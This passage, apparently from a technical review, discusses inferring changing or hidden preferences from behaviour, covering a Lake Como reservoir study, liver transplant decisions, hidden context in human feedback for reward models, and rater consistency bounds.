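The researchers extended the method to an agent whose reward changes over time and tried it on records from 1946 to 2010 for Lake Como in northern Italy. An operator there decides how much water to release each day, balancing flood risk on the shore against the needs of farms downstream. The method treats each year as one demonstration, divides the years into consecutive periods, and finds the boundaries and rewards that together fit best. The reward weights within each period add up to one.

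| Period | Limiting floods | Meeting demand for water | Avoiding drought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All years, one reward | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | at most 0.06 | at most 0.06 |
| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

There were also two early periods, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, which the researchers interpret as a time of learning to run the new dam. The later changes match the lake's highest recorded level, during the 1987 flood, and extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006. Interpreting the changes this way is more informative than labelling them from the fitted weights alone, because the historical record gives a reason for each one.

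But the match has weaknesses. The fit improved most when the number of periods rose from one to two, and more slowly after that. The researchers considered four or five periods suitable and preferred five because they were the easiest to interpret, so the history that seems to confirm the model also influenced its selection. They also note that the flood-control period begins in 1989, a year later than they would have expected. And the fitted data include the lake's level and inflow, so floods and droughts directly affect the inferred weights.

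Even if the dates are right, it is unclear whether any one operator's reward changed. Sixty-five years is longer than most careers, so a new period may reflect a new operator or new instructions. An operator who saw the 1987 flood may also have come to expect more floods without caring more about each one. Because the method gives each period its own reward and never returns to an earlier one, it can't show whether the flood-control reward recurs whenever the risk of flooding is high, as a situational value would.

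### Changing goals or growing knowledge

The same question about beliefs arises in medicine. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) models how US liver transplant decisions changed, using records of patients who registered between 1995 and 2020. Each time a liver becomes available, the decision-maker chooses a patient from the waiting list. The model describes each possible match by eight features, including the patient's age, whether the blood types are mismatched, and whether the patient is on life support.

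The decision-maker in this model does not know how much each feature matters for the outcome. Its belief about the feature weights is a normal distribution, which it updates after seeing what happens. At each decision it draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses them to make a Boltzmann choice. The analyst sees the patients and the choices but not how the decision-maker judged the outcomes, and so has to infer the whole sequence of beliefs from the patients and choices.

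Hüyük and colleagues give two versions. The stricter one assumes that beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and the data can conflict with that assumption. Suppose there is one feature, and the initial belief counts for as much as one observed outcome. The first outcome then moves the average belief halfway towards what that outcome suggests, while the hundredth moves it only 1% of the way. A sudden change after many years would therefore be hard to explain as steady learning from experience, and a new guideline would be a more plausible explanation.

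In the more flexible version, the centre of the belief follows a random walk that favours gradual change, as in dynamic IRL. The model does not connect these changes to outcomes. Replacing "what the clinicians believe each feature is worth" with "what the clinicians want" would not change the probability of any sequence of choices. This version can describe how the influence of each feature changed, but the modeller supplies the interpretation that the clinicians' knowledge changed.

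The distinction may not matter for the use the researchers propose. If policymakers introduce a guideline to give two factors more influence, the method can show that only one of them gained any. But the model treats transplant decisions across the country as one agent's choices. A factor could gain influence because clinicians changed their minds, or because hospitals that already emphasised it began to handle more transplants. Telling these explanations apart again requires repeated decisions by the same clinicians.

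### Comparisons used to train language models

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring answers. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. Their theorem, described in the first section, shows that the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

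One example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and don't need to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The numbers below are illustrative and based on 80% of users coming from high-income families.

| Answer about | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Average chance of winning a comparison |
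| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campus life | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Essay writing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average value but gets the lowest score, because 80% of users would rather see either of the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this rule gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers B, A, C, and 45% rank them A, B, C. B then wins 77.5% of its comparisons on average and A wins 72.5%, so the reward model scores B highest. If the 45% pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 55% and A scores highest. The hidden contexts in such data may therefore include strategy as well as values.

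Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. This can work without knowing who made each comparison. Suppose everyone finds an answer mediocre, with a value of 0. Under Boltzmann choice, it beats an answer worth −2 in 88% of comparisons and one worth +2 in 12%. An answer that half of people love and half hate beats each of those rivals about 50% of the time. An answer's win rates against different rivals therefore show how much opinions of it differ.

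They tested the method on a public data set in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and others to choose the answer that avoided complying with harmful requests. After they combined the two parts, the method detected the hidden context and showed high uncertainty where the two goals conflicted. Penalising uncertain answers also made the reward model less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. This shows that the method can find a difference that the data collectors created, but not how many kinds of values the raters already had.

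We also can't tell from the range of scores whether people differ from each other or each person varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context, along with random errors of judgement. The distinction doesn't affect their theorem, because the reward model aggregates over all three in the same way, but it matters to anyone who wants to serve a particular user.

### Sorting raters into groups

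A mixture of reward models could give each group of raters its own reward function. The EM algorithm for demonstrations applies directly if each rater's full set of answers is treated as one demonstration.

This only works if the data include who gave each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that reward models typically train on anonymous, combined data. Without identities, answers from the same person can't be linked, just as an analyst who sees only one junction per trip can't link choices made on the same trip.

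Even when each answer can be linked to a rater, most answers may reveal little about the rater's group. If two groups disagree sharply on one question in ten and agree on the rest, a rater who answers five random questions has a 59% chance of seeing none of the questions that divide them, and one who answers 20 still has a 12% chance. Choosing questions on which raters are likely to disagree would identify the groups much faster.

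Such groups would mainly describe differences between people. A reward model takes both the question and the answer as input, so a single reward can already represent someone who wants brief replies to factual questions and long ones to personal problems. The same person would need separate rewards only if their preferences also depended on something the question leaves out, such as their mood or the instructions they were given.

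The way the analyst divides the data determines what a good score means. Setting aside random comparisons has the same weakness as setting aside stretches of the mouse recordings, because the model has already seen the raters. Setting aside whole questions tests whether a group's reward applies to new topics. Setting aside whole raters tests whether the groups describe new people, and the model has to assign each new rater to a group from a few answers before predicting the rest. A model could pass the test on new questions and fail the one on new raters if, for example, it correctly identified a few people with stable preferences that nobody else shares.

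### Asking the same question twice

These groups cannot explain why a person would answer the same question differently when asked again. Siththaranjan and colleagues support their claim that annotators have diverse preferences by citing a report of high "intra-annotator disagreement", which literally means that annotators disagree with themselves. The researchers may have meant disagreement between annotators, which would have very different consequences for a mixture model.

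Suppose a rater prefers one answer to another with probability p each time they see the pair. Their two judgements then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that knew the rater perfectly could still predict only the more likely choice, so it would be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If a fraction r of all repeated judgements agree, the best possible accuracy is at least r and at most

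(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies if raters are certain about some questions and answer the others at random. The upper limit applies if they are equally unsure about every question.

| Repeated judgements that agree | Best possible accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 70% | 70% to 82% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

If raters give the same answer to a repeated question 70% of the time, perfect knowledge of the rater and the question could improve a model with 65% accuracy by at most 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. Reported accuracy of 90% would be a reason to check the test for data leakage.

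Comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other shows how much of the variation lies between people. Suppose two different raters agree on 60% of questions, and a rater asked twice gives the same answer 70% of the time. Half of the difference, 0.05, is the average variance between raters in p. The total variance in answers to a question is half of the 40% disagreement between raters, or 0.20. Lasting differences between people then account for a quarter of the variation, and no number of groups can explain more. For the towns at the start of this section, the same calculation shows that lasting differences between drivers explain 64% of the variation in choices at a junction in town A and none of it in town B.

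The other three quarters could come from carelessness or from situations that changed between the two judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues allow the hidden context to be random noise drawn afresh for every comparison, so a context in their sense can account for any inconsistency. To find out whether a real situation is involved, an experimenter could repeat some questions within the hour and others a month later. Raters may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent after an hour than they are. If agreement still fell over the month among people who did not remember, some of their preferences would have drifted or depended on circumstances. The experimenter could then check whether anything recorded at the time, such as the rater's instructions or workload, predicted which answers changed.
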